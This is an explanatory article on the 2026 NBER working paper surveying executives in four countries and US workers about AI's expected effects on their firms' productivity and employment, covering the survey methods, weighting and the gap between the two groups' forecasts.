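# What executives and workers expect AI to do to jobs and productivity: the 2026 NBER survey

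## What the surveys asked and how the percentages were calculated

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, is a working paper about the effects that executives and employees attribute to AI at their workplaces. Its thirteen authors work at the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Germany's Bundesbank and several universities, including Stanford, King's College London and Macquarie. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates economists' working papers, issued it in February 2026 and a revised version in March. Its two headline forecasts cover the next three years. Nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. About 3,000 US workers expected a smaller productivity gain of 0.9% and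 a 0.5% rise in employment.

All of these figures are own-firm effects, meaning the change that respondents attribute to AI at their own firm or employer, rather than across the national economy. Yotzov and colleagues chose this approach because no technologist or professional forecaster knows how AI will affect every part of the economy, but a finance director at a haulage company may have a fair idea of how it will affect that company. The researchers average many such answers.

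### The five surveys

Executives answered four of the surveys, all of which were running before the research teams added questions about AI. The workers' answers come from a separate US survey.

| Survey | Country | Run by | When it asked about AI | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) | US | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | November 2025 | about 1,100 firms |
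| Decision Maker Panel (DMP) | UK | Bank of England | November 2025 to January 2026 | about 2,000 firms |
| Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms (BOP-F) | Germany | Deutsche Bundesbank | January 2026 | about 2,500 firms |
| Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (BOSS) | Australia | Macquarie University | 1–8 December 2025 | 602 firms |
| Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) | US | WFH Research | December 2025 | about 3,000 workers |

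The US and UK counts come from slides that Yotzov and colleagues presented in June 2026, which give a slightly higher German count of 2,700.

Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up about 70% of those answering for their firms in the American panel, 87% in the Australian one and over 90% in the British one. The German survey goes to chief executives and finance chiefs. The panels differ more in the firms they cover. The DMP covers businesses with ten or more employees. The Bundesbank draws its sample from the official business register and accepts almost any firm with at least one employee or more than €12,500 in annual turnover, so it reaches much smaller businesses. It also splits its panel into three groups and contacts one each month, which roughly explains why it received about 2,500 responses in January, compared with 8,000 to 9,000 a quarter.

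In the United States and Britain, staff phone executives to confirm their position and company before adding them to the online panel. A team at the University of Nottingham makes the British calls, and Atlanta Fed staff verify identities for the SBU. A central bank's name helps recruitment, since a finance director who would ignore a market research firm may well take a call on behalf of the Bank of England.

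Neither panel pays its members. Paid online surveys of a narrow group attract impostors, because anyone who claims to be a chief executive can collect the fee. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandler and Paolacci in which impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents. SBU members answer because they want to share their views, keep up a relationship with the Federal Reserve and see the results, and perhaps out of civic duty. In the February version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that they either do not pay respondents or, for the Australian data, rely on checks against falsified answers.

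Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys with different kinds of respondents. McKinsey's 2025 survey, which paid people to respond online, found that 88% of organisations used AI. A US Census Bureau survey put the figure at around 9% in 2024. The Census survey is unpaid and nationally representative, but its respondents are typically not executives and may not know what their firm uses. The figure was 69% in the four executive panels, whose respondents were verified or at least checked.

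The workers' survey cannot verify people in the same way. The SWAA is a monthly online survey of US residents aged 20 to 64, and it uses trick questions as attention checks to filter out careless respondents. A later edition of the questionnaire, WFH Research's *Questions and Responses SWAA August 2026* (2026), has three of them. Respondents must add 3 and 4, follow an instruction to type 33 when asked how many big cities they have lived in, and follow another to choose purple when asked the colour of grass. For the December 2025 results, Yotzov and colleagues kept people who had worked for pay in the week before the survey and passed the attention checks. They then reweighted the answers so that the mix of age, sex, education and earnings matched the US population of 2024.

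For the forecasts, the researchers also excluded the self-employed and contractors, leaving wage and salary employees. "Worker" in this survey means anyone on a payroll, including salaried managers. The survey has no British, German or Australian equivalent. The researchers use a separate survey of about 2,000 UK employees only for how many hours a week people use AI.

Of the four panels, only the British one had an earlier round of AI questions, between February and April 2025. The teams planned to repeat the survey every six months. In their June slides, they scheduled the next round for May to July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

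### The questions and the five answers

Executives reported how AI adoption had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect that number over the next three. They answered the same two questions about the volume of sales per employee. Workers answered parallel questions about the number of people who work for their employer and their employer's sales per worker.

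Yotzov and colleagues describe the two sets of questions as identical. They are close in substance, but the printed wordings differ in two places. The executives' question about the future is a separate sentence containing the words "how do you expect". The workers' version opens once, in the past tense, with "How has the adoption of Artificial Intelligence technologies affected", and then lists both periods, so workers must read the second half as a request for a forecast. The executives' question also specifies the *volume* of sales, while the workers' question has only "sales per worker", with "productivity" in brackets.

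Productivity in this survey is the volume of sales per employee, where volume means the quantity sold with price changes taken out. A firm that raises its prices by 5% and sells the same goods with the same staff has not become more productive. The measure is a proxy because a firm's sales include the value of parts and services it buys from other companies. A company that hands its payroll department's work to a contractor can raise its sales per employee without anybody working better.

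It is also a ratio, and AI can move it from either end. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells 1,000 units a year, or 10 per employee. If AI lets it sell 1,020 units with the same staff, productivity rises by 2%. If AI lets it sell the same 1,000 units with 98 people, productivity also rises by about 2%. Only the employment answer separates the two cases. For the same reason, Yotzov and colleagues add the two effects together to get implied output, the change in the firm's total sales volume. For the executives this is 1.44% minus 0.68%, or 0.76%, which the abstract rounds to 0.8%. (Strictly the two changes multiply, but at this size that lowers the answer by only about a hundredth of a point.)

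Respondents chose one of five answers rather than writing in a percentage, and the researchers converted each answer into a number. The wording below follows the August 2026 questionnaire for workers. The executives' scale has the same five steps and the same dividing line at 5%.

| Answer | Value in the averages |
|---|---|
| Large positive influence, adding 5% or more | +7.5% |
| Minor positive influence, adding less than 5% | +2.5% |
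| No material impact | 0% |
| Minor negative influence, subtracting less than 5% | −2.5% |
| Large negative influence, subtracting 5% or more | −7.5% |

### From answers to averages

The values in the right-hand column come from midpoint coding. The 2.5% is halfway between zero and 5%. The 7.5% would be the midpoint of a band from 5% to 10%, but it is more of a convention because the top answer has no upper limit. An executive who expects a 30% gain counts the same as one who expects 6%. The averages therefore depend partly on the values the researchers chose.

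The executives' productivity forecast shows how the sum works. In the pooled results, 25% of firms expected a small gain and 12% a large one:

- small gains: 0.25 × 2.5% = 0.625%
- large gains: 0.12 × 7.5% = 0.9%

Together these make 1.525%. Another 60% of firms expected no effect, so they add nothing. The remaining 3% or so expected a fall. If all of them chose the minor negative answer, they would subtract 0.03 × 2.5%, or 0.075%, which leaves 1.45%. The published average is 1.44%, and rounding in the shares is more than enough to explain the difference.

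The 1.4% figure is an average, and no executive gave it as an answer. Most firms expected no change, and the average comes almost entirely from the 37% that expected a gain.

The American, British and German results are employment-weighted, meaning that each firm counts in proportion to the number of people it employs. Suppose one firm with 1,000 employees expects to lose 2.5% of its jobs and another with 10 employees expects no change. A plain average of the two is −1.25%. Employment weighting gives a fall of almost 2.5%, because the firms together expect to lose 25 of their 1,010 jobs. This is the right way to calculate the percentage change in the firms' combined workforce, but it only approximates the change in their productivity. A group's combined sales per employee depends more on the firms with the most sales, which are not necessarily the ones with the most staff.

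The Australian results are unweighted, so a firm with ten employees counts as much as one with 5,000. This could understate the changes Australian businesses expect. In the British data, larger firms expected both bigger job losses and bigger productivity gains. If the same holds in Australia, an unweighted average gives too much weight to small firms, which expect smaller changes.

Yotzov and colleagues pooled the results from the four countries by weighting each national average by its number of survey responses. The pooled averages are the headline 1.4% productivity gain and 0.7% fall in employment. Based on the sample sizes in the table of surveys, Germany has about 40% of the weight, the United Kingdom 32%, the United States 18% and Australia 10%. Applying these weights to the national figures gives 1.44% and 0.67%, within a hundredth of a point of the published numbers.

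Each country's weight in the pooled figures depends on the size of its survey panel and has little to do with the size of its economy. The United States has more workers than the other three countries combined, but American executives, who expected the largest productivity gains, have less than a fifth of the weight. German executives, who expected almost no change in employment, have two fifths. A larger American sample would have moved both headline numbers further from zero, even if no executive had changed an answer.

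Yotzov and colleagues also plot 90% confidence intervals around the averages. These intervals reflect random variation in which firms answered, but not uncertainty from the choice of 2.5% and 7.5% or from the mix of countries.

### The February and March versions

The headline forecasts are the same in both versions of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues. The most visible change is in the abstract's sentence about the past three years, which put the share of firms reporting no impact on either employment or productivity at "over 80%" in February and "nine-in-ten" in March. The data had not changed, since the body of the February version already gave more than 90% for employment and 89% for productivity. The two abstracts may be consistent. If 90% of firms report no effect on jobs and 89% report none on productivity, the share reporting no effect on both could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. Readers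 will see both figures because NBER's web page for the paper carries the February abstract.

The revision also expanded the discussion of what the employment forecast leaves out. The February version noted in a footnote that AI may create jobs at new firms, which the panels cannot cover. The March version moved this into the main text and added a second omission. When productivity gains raise profits and wages or lower prices, people have more to spend, and their spending can create jobs elsewhere. The surveys did not ask executives to forecast those jobs.

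## The executives' forecast of fewer jobs and higher productivity

Executives in all four countries expected AI to raise productivity at their firms. American and British executives expected it to cut employment by more than 1% over three years, while German and Australian executives expected almost no change on average. The table gives Yotzov and colleagues' figures for the effects executives expected at their own firms over the next three years.

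| | Productivity | Employment | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | +1.44% | −0.68% | +0.76% |
| United States | +2.25% | −1.19% | +1.06% |
| United Kingdom | +1.86% | −1.36% | +0.50% |
| Germany | +0.87% | −0.06% | +0.81% |
| Australia | +0.92% | +0.05% | +0.96% |

Executives forecast a pooled fall in employment that Yotzov and colleagues convert into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. Almost all of the fall comes from the American and British panels.

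Part of the expected productivity gain comes from dividing sales among fewer staff. In Britain, the expected 1.36% cut in staff would produce about three-quarters of the 1.86% productivity gain even if AI added nothing to sales. Expected staff cuts account for just over half of the American gain and very little of the German one. German executives forecast the smallest productivity gain of the four groups, yet they expected AI to add more to their firms' sales than British executives did.

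### Most firms expected no effect

Across the four countries, 63% of firms expected AI to have no effect on their employment over the next three years. 8% expected it to cut employment by 5% or more, and 18% expected a smaller cut. The remaining firms, about 11%, expected AI to add jobs. For productivity, 60% expected no effect and almost all the rest expected a gain.

When each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the 8% of firms expecting large job cuts lower the average forecast by 0.6 points, more than the 0.45 points from the 18% expecting small cuts. Firms expecting to add jobs offset about a third of the combined reduction.

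Three-quarters of firms expected to be using some form of AI within three years, but only 40% expected any effect on productivity. At least 35% of firms therefore expected to use AI and see no material change in sales per employee.

On average, firms in Germany and Australia forecast almost no change in employment, but for different reasons. Fewer German firms than American or British ones expected a change in either direction. In Australia, 16% of firms expected AI to reduce their employment and 16% expected an increase, so there was a fair amount of disagreement behind the average.

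### A much larger effect than in the past three years

Executives reported that AI had changed very little at their firms so far.

| Past three years | Firms reporting no productivity effect | Average productivity effect | Firms reporting no employment effect | Average employment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 89% | +0.29% | over 90% | 0.00% |
| United States | 91% | +0.24% | 89% | −0.09% |
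| United Kingdom | 89% | +0.29% | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 91% | +0.24% | 95% | +0.07% |
| Australia | 79% | +0.49% | 81% | +0.32% |

These three years cover nearly all the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Executives expected AI's effect on productivity to be about five times as large over the next three years. American executives expected a ninefold increase in the productivity effect, and British executives expected a nearly tenfold increase in the effect on jobs.

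New adopters can account for little of the forecast change, because 69% of firms already used AI at the time of the survey and executives expected that share to reach only 75%. The forecast depends mainly on existing users getting far more out of AI than they have so far. There is some evidence of heavier use among British executives. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share who never used AI at work fell from 45% to 25%, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. That is still not much time, and an executive's own use is only a rough guide to use in the rest of the firm.

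Other evidence supports the executives' account of the past. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed American data for the Federal Reserve Board, doing most of the analysis in June 2026. They found that AI had had small and mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on national productivity. American productivity growth had picked up, but they attributed this mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They found that most firms either did not use AI or did not use it very intensively, which would explain why so many executives had seen no effect.

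### Why executives' forecasts might be right

Yotzov and colleagues argue against extrapolating from the past, which would give a forecast of another 0.3% or so. They argue that AI is changing so fast that even sophisticated projections from the recent past can go badly wrong. They are also wary of historical analogies, since AI may transform work faster than earlier technologies did, and of theoretical models that lack good data.

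The survey instead pools the knowledge of executives, each reporting on one firm. A hotel group's finance director, for example, knows which tasks take up staff time, what software the company has bought and whether last year's trial worked. Executives have good reason to be well informed about their own businesses, and their year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment have been reasonably accurate.

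Executives also make many of the decisions they are forecasting, so a chief executive's expectation that AI will reduce the workforce by 3% is partly a plan. Workers do not set the hiring budget, though they may know more about how well the tools perform.

This argument supports the employment forecast better than the productivity one. A firm can choose how many people to employ, but its sales also depend on its customers and on whether competitors adopt the same tools. The argument is also weaker for the end of the three years, because a hiring budget for 2026 is a poor guide to hiring in 2028.

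### British sectors and larger firms

Yotzov and colleagues give the most detail for Britain, where they could match survey answers to company accounts. Executives in all 14 sectors expected AI to reduce employment. The table shows the sectors with the largest and smallest expected effects, and a few in between.

| UK sector | Productivity | Employment | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | +2.8% | −1.3% | +1.5% |
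| Administrative and support services | +2.5% | −1.4% | +1.1% |
| Professional and scientific services | +2.5% | −1.2% | +1.3% |
| Wholesale and retail | +1.9% | −2.0% | −0.1% |
| Health | +1.6% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Accommodation and food | +1.2% | −1.8% | −0.6% |
| Recreational services | +1.0% | −0.7% | +0.3% |
| Construction | +0.7% | −0.8% | −0.1% |
| Other production (including farming, mining, energy and water) | +0.4% | −0.7% | −0.3% |

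The forecasts for information and professional services are unsurprising, since staff there mostly work with text, data and code. The hotel and restaurant forecasts are odd because the employment and productivity figures together imply that AI will reduce the sector's sales volume by 0.6%, and few businesses buy software to sell less. Some may expect to lose customers to rivals that use AI better. Sampling error could also explain the result, since about 2,000 firms across 14 sectors is an average of roughly 140 per sector. Or executives may be attributing to AI some job cuts that they would make anyway. Accommodation and food had the lowest AI use of any British sector, at 58% of firms compared with 87% in professional and scientific services, so its forecast of the second-largest job cuts deserves some caution.

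Larger firms expected bigger job cuts. Yotzov and colleagues ran a regression on 2,793 British firms, comparing firms in the same industry and survey round and holding pay, productivity, age and recent growth constant. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of employment is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. This means a retailer with 1,000 employees would expect a cut about 0.46 percentage points deeper than an otherwise similar retailer with 100.

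Larger firms also expected higher productivity gains, by about 0.35 points for each tenfold increase in size. Firms that paid higher wages expected higher gains too. Firms with older directors expected smaller productivity gains and smaller job cuts.

Firms that planned to grow expected AI to eliminate fewer jobs. For each extra percentage point of expected employment growth, the expected effect of AI on employment was about 0.05 points less negative. A firm planning to shrink by 5% would expect AI to cut about half a point more of its workforce than a similar firm planning to grow by 5%. Some firms may have planned to shrink because of AI, but executives who already intended to cut staff may have used AI as a convenient explanation. The regression cannot separate the two.

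### British forecasts became more negative on jobs during 2025

In early 2025, when the British panel was first asked about AI, executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years and raise productivity by 1.5%. In the round that ran from November to January, they expected a 1.4% reduction in employment and a 1.9% rise in productivity. Over the same period, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%.

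British executives' employment forecast fell by more than their productivity forecast rose, so the implied gain in total sales from AI slipped from about 0.7% to 0.5%. With only two survey rounds, it is hard to know whether this was the start of a trend.

### Cutting jobs by hiring fewer people

Yotzov and colleagues asked some British executives how much of the expected reduction in jobs would come from hiring fewer people and how much from more existing employees leaving. The executives expected about two-thirds to come from lower hiring, so much of the effect would fall on people looking for work. Under the average British forecast, a firm with 1,000 employees would have 13 or 14 fewer jobs after three years, about nine of them because of lower hiring.

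Very few firms answered this question. The researchers asked it of half the British firms surveyed in January 2026, or one-sixth of the full British sample, and only if they expected AI to reduce their employment. One-sixth of about 2,000 firms is roughly 330. If around a quarter to a third of those expected cuts, the result comes from about 80 to 110 executives, all in Britain. That is enough to suggest that most of the reduction would come from lower hiring, but not to establish the exact share. NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), gives the two-thirds figure directly after the four-country forecasts without mentioning that it comes from a small group of only British firms.

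Danish payroll records also link AI adoption to lower employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. It was concentrated in the occupations that AI can affect most, where employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others.

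Bonin and colleagues found the effect in Denmark only in firms with fewer than the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, while larger British firms expected deeper cuts than smaller ones. Both could be right, because the Danish data cover what early adopters did up to 2025, while the British executives were forecasting to 2028, and large firms may take longer to reorganise. The small Danish adopters employed too few people to affect the country's total employment, which is consistent with the near-zero average effect that executives reported for the past.

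British job advertisements offer weaker evidence. Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared 26 occupations and found that online vacancies had fallen more in those more exposed to AI. The rank correlation was strong, at −0.70, where −1 would mean that the order of exposure exactly matched the order of decline. But the same occupations could have lost vacancies for other reasons, such as a general slowdown in office hiring.

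### Germany and Australia

Yotzov and colleagues suggest that more regulated labour markets may explain the small employment effects in Germany and Australia, but they do not test this.

The German figures fit the idea fairly well. Where dismissing people is slow or expensive, a firm might use AI to sell more with its existing staff. German executives expected output to rise by 0.81% with almost no change in employment. But if other countries resemble Britain, most job cuts would come from lower hiring, which rules on dismissal do not prevent. Regulation also does little to explain why Australian executives thought AI had already raised employment at their firms by 0.32%.

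A simpler possible explanation is that fewer firms used AI in Germany (65%) and Australia (59%) than in Britain (71%) or the United States (78%). Lower use could reduce both the productivity gains and the job cuts that executives expect, regardless of labour laws. Four countries are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

The Australian results are not weighted by employment, but this probably explains only part of the 1.4-point gap between Britain and Australia. The average British employment forecast is −1.36% in the weighted results and −0.9% in the regression sample, where firms appear to count equally. These figures differ by less than half a point, and some of that difference arises because the regression sample includes answers from early 2025, when forecasts were milder. The very small firms in the German panel have little influence on its average, which is weighted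 by employment.

### Results since January 2026

The Atlanta Fed published the American results on 24 December 2025, before the working paper came out. Its next three monthly releases led with interest rates and prices. The main later result from the panels comes from Britain and describes the past.

*Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports an estimate from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November. DMP firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years, compared with 0.29% in the previous winter's estimate. The Bank calculated that the 0.5% gain amounted to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 and called the effect modest.

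The British forecast of 1.86% over three years is about 0.6% a year. The two backward-looking estimates cover overlapping periods, and the months that dropped out came early, when AI probably had little effect. Most of the 0.2-point increase between them therefore probably happened in 2026. That would be faster than before, but less than half the pace needed to meet the forecast if gains were even. Executives did not say the gains would be even, so the forecast could still be right if most of the gains come in 2027 and 2028.

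In a separate survey, the accounting firm Deloitte found that 52% of UK chief financial officers expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year, as The Straits Times reported in *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Only 26% of firms in the four executive panels had expected cuts, and over three years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Deloitte surveys mainly large companies, and large companies expected the deepest cuts in the DMP. The 52% is also a share of finance chiefs, so it does not measure how many jobs they expect to cut.

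## The workers' forecast of more jobs and smaller productivity gains

American workers expected AI to raise employment at their own employers by 0.45% over three years, which Yotzov and colleagues round to 0.5%. For an employer with 1,000 staff, that means four or five more jobs, whereas the average American executive's forecast implies about 12 fewer. Workers expected AI to raise productivity by 0.92%, about two-fifths of the gain American executives expected. The table shows the workers' average answers in the December 2025 SWAA.

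| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +0.49% | +0.92% |
| Employment | +0.33% | +0.45% |
| Implied output | +0.82% | +1.37% |

Both productivity figures match the Australian executives' to two decimal places. This may be chance, since in their text Yotzov and colleagues also give a 0.9% forecast for each group.

The workers' answers imply a larger gain in output than the 1.06% implied by the American executives' answers. Workers were therefore less optimistic than executives about sales per employee but more optimistic about total sales. Nobody asked them about total sales directly, so they may not have had such an increase in mind.

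With midpoint coding, a minority of optimists can produce an average of 0.45%. For example, if nobody chose the two extreme answers (a large increase or a large decrease), the average would be 0.45% if 28% of workers expected a small increase in staff, 10% expected a small decrease and 62% expected no effect. Still, the positive average is unlikely to be due to chance in who answered. Even if all of the roughly 3,000 workers had chosen one of the two extreme answers, the standard error (a measure of random variation in the average) would be only about 0.14 percentage points before reweighting.

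### Workers expected more of what they had already seen

Workers expected AI's effect on employment to be about a third larger over the next three years than over the last three, and its effect on productivity to be nearly twice as large. American executives expected a much bigger change from the last three years, with the productivity effect growing ninefold and job losses thirteenfold.

The two groups also disagreed about the past three years. Workers thought AI had added 0.33% to employment at their employers, while American executives thought it had removed 0.09%. That gap is 0.42 points, compared with 1.64 points between their forecasts. So about a quarter of the forecast gap would remain if both groups expected the last three years to repeat. The rest comes mainly from executives expecting a sharp change.

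It is unclear whether workers still hold this view. WFH Research asked the same two questions again in August 2026, but *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which covers that round, includes no new forecasts of employers' staffing or productivity. It does show that the share of people using generative AI for their jobs has risen since December 2024.

### Why workers' forecasts might be right

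Workers know things about AI that may never reach the finance director. A claims handler at an insurer, for example, knows whether an AI assistant drafts usable letters, how long the corrections take and what the team does with the time saved. Workers also use AI at least as much as executives do. Those in the SWAA used generative AI at work for an average of 1.8 hours a week, counting non-users as zero, compared with 1.5 hours of AI use for executives. UK employees averaged about two hours in a separate survey.

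Workers' experience with AI could justify a modest productivity forecast. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Kemp reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Among employees at organisations that had adopted AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Kemp suggests that AI is helping people with particular tasks while many employers have yet to redesign jobs around it. Writing first drafts faster does not raise sales per employee unless employees use the time saved to serve more customers.

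The same distinction might explain why workers estimated a past productivity gain twice as large as American executives did, because workers notice the time they save, while executives are more likely to look at sales.

Workers also had little reason to think that AI was already destroying many jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, calculated that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found employment flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers.

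In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This seems to conflict with the workers' forecast of more jobs, but such losses could still be rare, because respondents were counting everyone they knew. If each respondent knew the work history of 50 people, and the losses struck at random, a rate of about 0.6% would produce the 27%. Some of those people may also have lost their jobs for other reasons.

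Given this record, expecting more of the same is a reasonable starting point, and a forecast of sudden change needs an extra argument. The main weakness of the workers' view is that they may not notice how employers cut jobs. British executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from lower hiring, and existing staff can overlook a vacancy that is never advertised. Workers may also be unaware of some of the AI their employers use. In Gallup's survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices, while 78% of American firms in the executive survey used some form of it. The questions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

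### Employers that adopt AI are also hiring

Gallup asked employees whether their organisation was hiring and expanding its workforce, or letting people go and reducing it. The table gives Kemp's figures for employers that had and had not adopted AI. The last column is the share reporting expansion minus the share reporting reduction.

| Employer | Expanding | Reducing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
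| All sizes, adopted AI | 34% | 23% | +11 points |
| All sizes, not adopted | 28% | 16% | +12 points |
| 10,000 or more staff, adopted AI | 30% | 33% | −3 points |
| 10,000 or more staff, not adopted | 36% | 23% | +13 points |

For a typical worker at an employer that uses AI, reports of growth are more common than reports of cuts. A worker who sees new software and new colleagues arrive in the same year has little reason to think the software is replacing people.

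Gallup's data are better evidence that AI has not caused widespread job cuts than that it creates jobs. The balance between expanding and reducing staff is almost the same at employers that have adopted AI and those that have not. Adopters were more likely to be doing either, and 27% of their employees reported highly disruptive changes in the past year, compared with 17% at non-adopters. Gallup also asked about staffing changes for any reason, not just AI. A growing company may buy AI because it has money to spend, and its employees may then credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

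Gallup's results for the largest employers count against the workers' forecast of more jobs. Among those that had adopted AI, reports of reductions slightly outnumbered reports of expansion, while at large non-adopters reports of expansion were well ahead. This is consistent with the British survey, in which executives of larger firms expected deeper cuts. It also means that the balance at small and medium-sized adopters must be better than the overall +11 points. The pattern by size may differ elsewhere, since Bonin and colleagues found job losses only at smaller adopters in Danish payroll records. Gallup's figures are also shares of employees, so a report of cuts counts the same whether the company cut 50 jobs or 5,000.

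### Americans are gloomier about AI and jobs in general

Far fewer people are optimistic about employment when pollsters ask about the whole country. In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade and only 6% expected it to increase them, Semafor reported. More people expected a reduction than in past years, according to Gallup (2026).

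Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported similar pessimism in the first release of a monthly index by the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience. More than 7,300 US adults answered online between 1 and 26 October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would lead to faster economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Someone who expects no change in the number of jobs could also answer the second question negatively, so the 30.4 points do not measure expected losses alone. Even so, growth with few new jobs is closer to the executives' forecast than to the workers'.

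Both of these polls include retired people and others outside the workforce, but workers are also pessimistic. For *AI at Work* (2026), the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,533 US adults in the workforce between 11 and 16 June, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting workers under more pressure, rather than better by freeing up time and helping with harder tasks, and 51% thought the benefits would go only or mostly to business owners and executives.

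The two-thirds figure does not measure expected job losses alone, because the answer combined fewer jobs with more pressure. A nurse who expects the hospital to keep all its staff but work them harder would probably have chosen that answer too.

Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss caused by AI was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of Americans held it. WFH Research collected the workers' forecasts around the same time, so the difference from the SWAA does not come from a change in mood after December 2025.

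### Fewer workers expect to lose their own jobs

Workers are less pessimistic about their own jobs than about work in general. In Gallup's February survey, 18% of employees thought AI or automation was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% among those whose employer had adopted AI, which implies about 15% among everyone else.

The survey by Groundwork Collaborative and Ipsos found a similar contrast within one group of respondents. Two-thirds were pessimistic about work in general, but only 10% of those earning less than $50,000 and 5% of high earners expected AI to replace their own job. Among workers with a college degree, 46% believed AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education.

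Among unemployed people, 41% said that AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed people. The SWAA forecasts do not include answers from unemployed people.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much of people's current work AI would be able to do by 2030. They surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the study. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 staff, both surveyed in August 2026. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working time, while Anthropic staff expected 75%. Only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work, compared with over half of Anthropic staff.

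Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar among US workers and Anthropic staff, who disagreed far more about how capable AI would become than about what a capable AI would do to jobs. Still, an employee who expects AI to be able to do 28% of their work does not necessarily expect a 28% chance of dismissal, since other tasks may fill the time.

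Perhaps the same is true of executives and workers in the NBER survey. Workers who expect less from AI would forecast smaller productivity gains and fewer job losses, as they did. This would explain a forecast of almost no change in employment, but not a forecast of more jobs. To forecast more jobs, workers must also expect AI to help their employer grow, or attribute to AI some growth that they expect anyway.

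Anthropic surveyed Claude users for *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, published in April 2026. Those who reported the largest gains in speed were more concerned about losing work to AI, as were people in roles more exposed to it. Claude users are not typical workers, but this complicates the argument that employees are optimistic because they have direct experience with the technology.

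### Own employer, own job and the economy

WFH Research's August 2026 questionnaire for workers includes three kinds of question about AI and employment, and a careful person can answer each one differently.

| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own employer | How AI adoption affects the number of employees | Five steps, from adding 5% or more to subtracting 5% or more |
| Own job | How concerned the worker is that AI may make it obsolete | Four steps, from very concerned to not at all concerned |
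| People in general | Whether advances in AI will change the number of job opportunities | Increase, no change or decrease |

The +0.45% forecast comes from the question about the employer. It is a net figure, so it is compatible with a lot of fear about individual jobs. Suppose that over the next three years an insurer with 1,000 staff eliminates 20 clerical jobs because of AI and creates 25 in sales and software. Its employment rises by 0.5%, but 20 people still lose their jobs. A clerk there could correctly forecast more jobs at the company and still fear losing their own.

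Answers about tasks can also differ greatly from answers about a business. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's views on AI's capabilities, adoption and time savings into Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, according to PyTorchKR. The SWAA forecasts imply that AI will add less than 0.5% a year to employers' output. The 5.4% includes growth from all causes and depends on the model, but few of the workers who forecast their employer's sales can have expected economic growth close to that rate.

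Workers' forecasts for their own employers are harder to reconcile with forecasts for the country. If a representative group of workers were right on average, existing employers would add jobs overall because of AI. National employment could still fall if AI caused businesses to close, discouraged new ones from opening, or had its worst effects after the three years. The Bentley-Gallup question covered a decade, so answers to it could reflect those later effects.

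Another possibility is that people judge what they know firsthand more favorably than what they hear about in the news, as they often do in polls about crime and schools. In that case, the average worker is either too optimistic about their employer or too pessimistic about the country. Barrero and colleagues publish the SWAA's individual answers for free, so researchers could check how many of the people who expect AI to add jobs at their own workplace also expect it to leave fewer opportunities for everyone else.

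## How much of the gap comes from the survey method

The headline expectations gap compares executives in four countries with workers in the United States alone. German executives, who expected AI to have almost no effect on employment, account for about 40% of the weight in the executive average, but no German workers answered the survey. The gap is larger when American executives are compared only with American workers.

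| | Executives | US workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, executives in four countries | −0.68% | +0.45% | 1.13 points |
| Employment, US executives only | −1.19% | +0.45% | 1.64 points |
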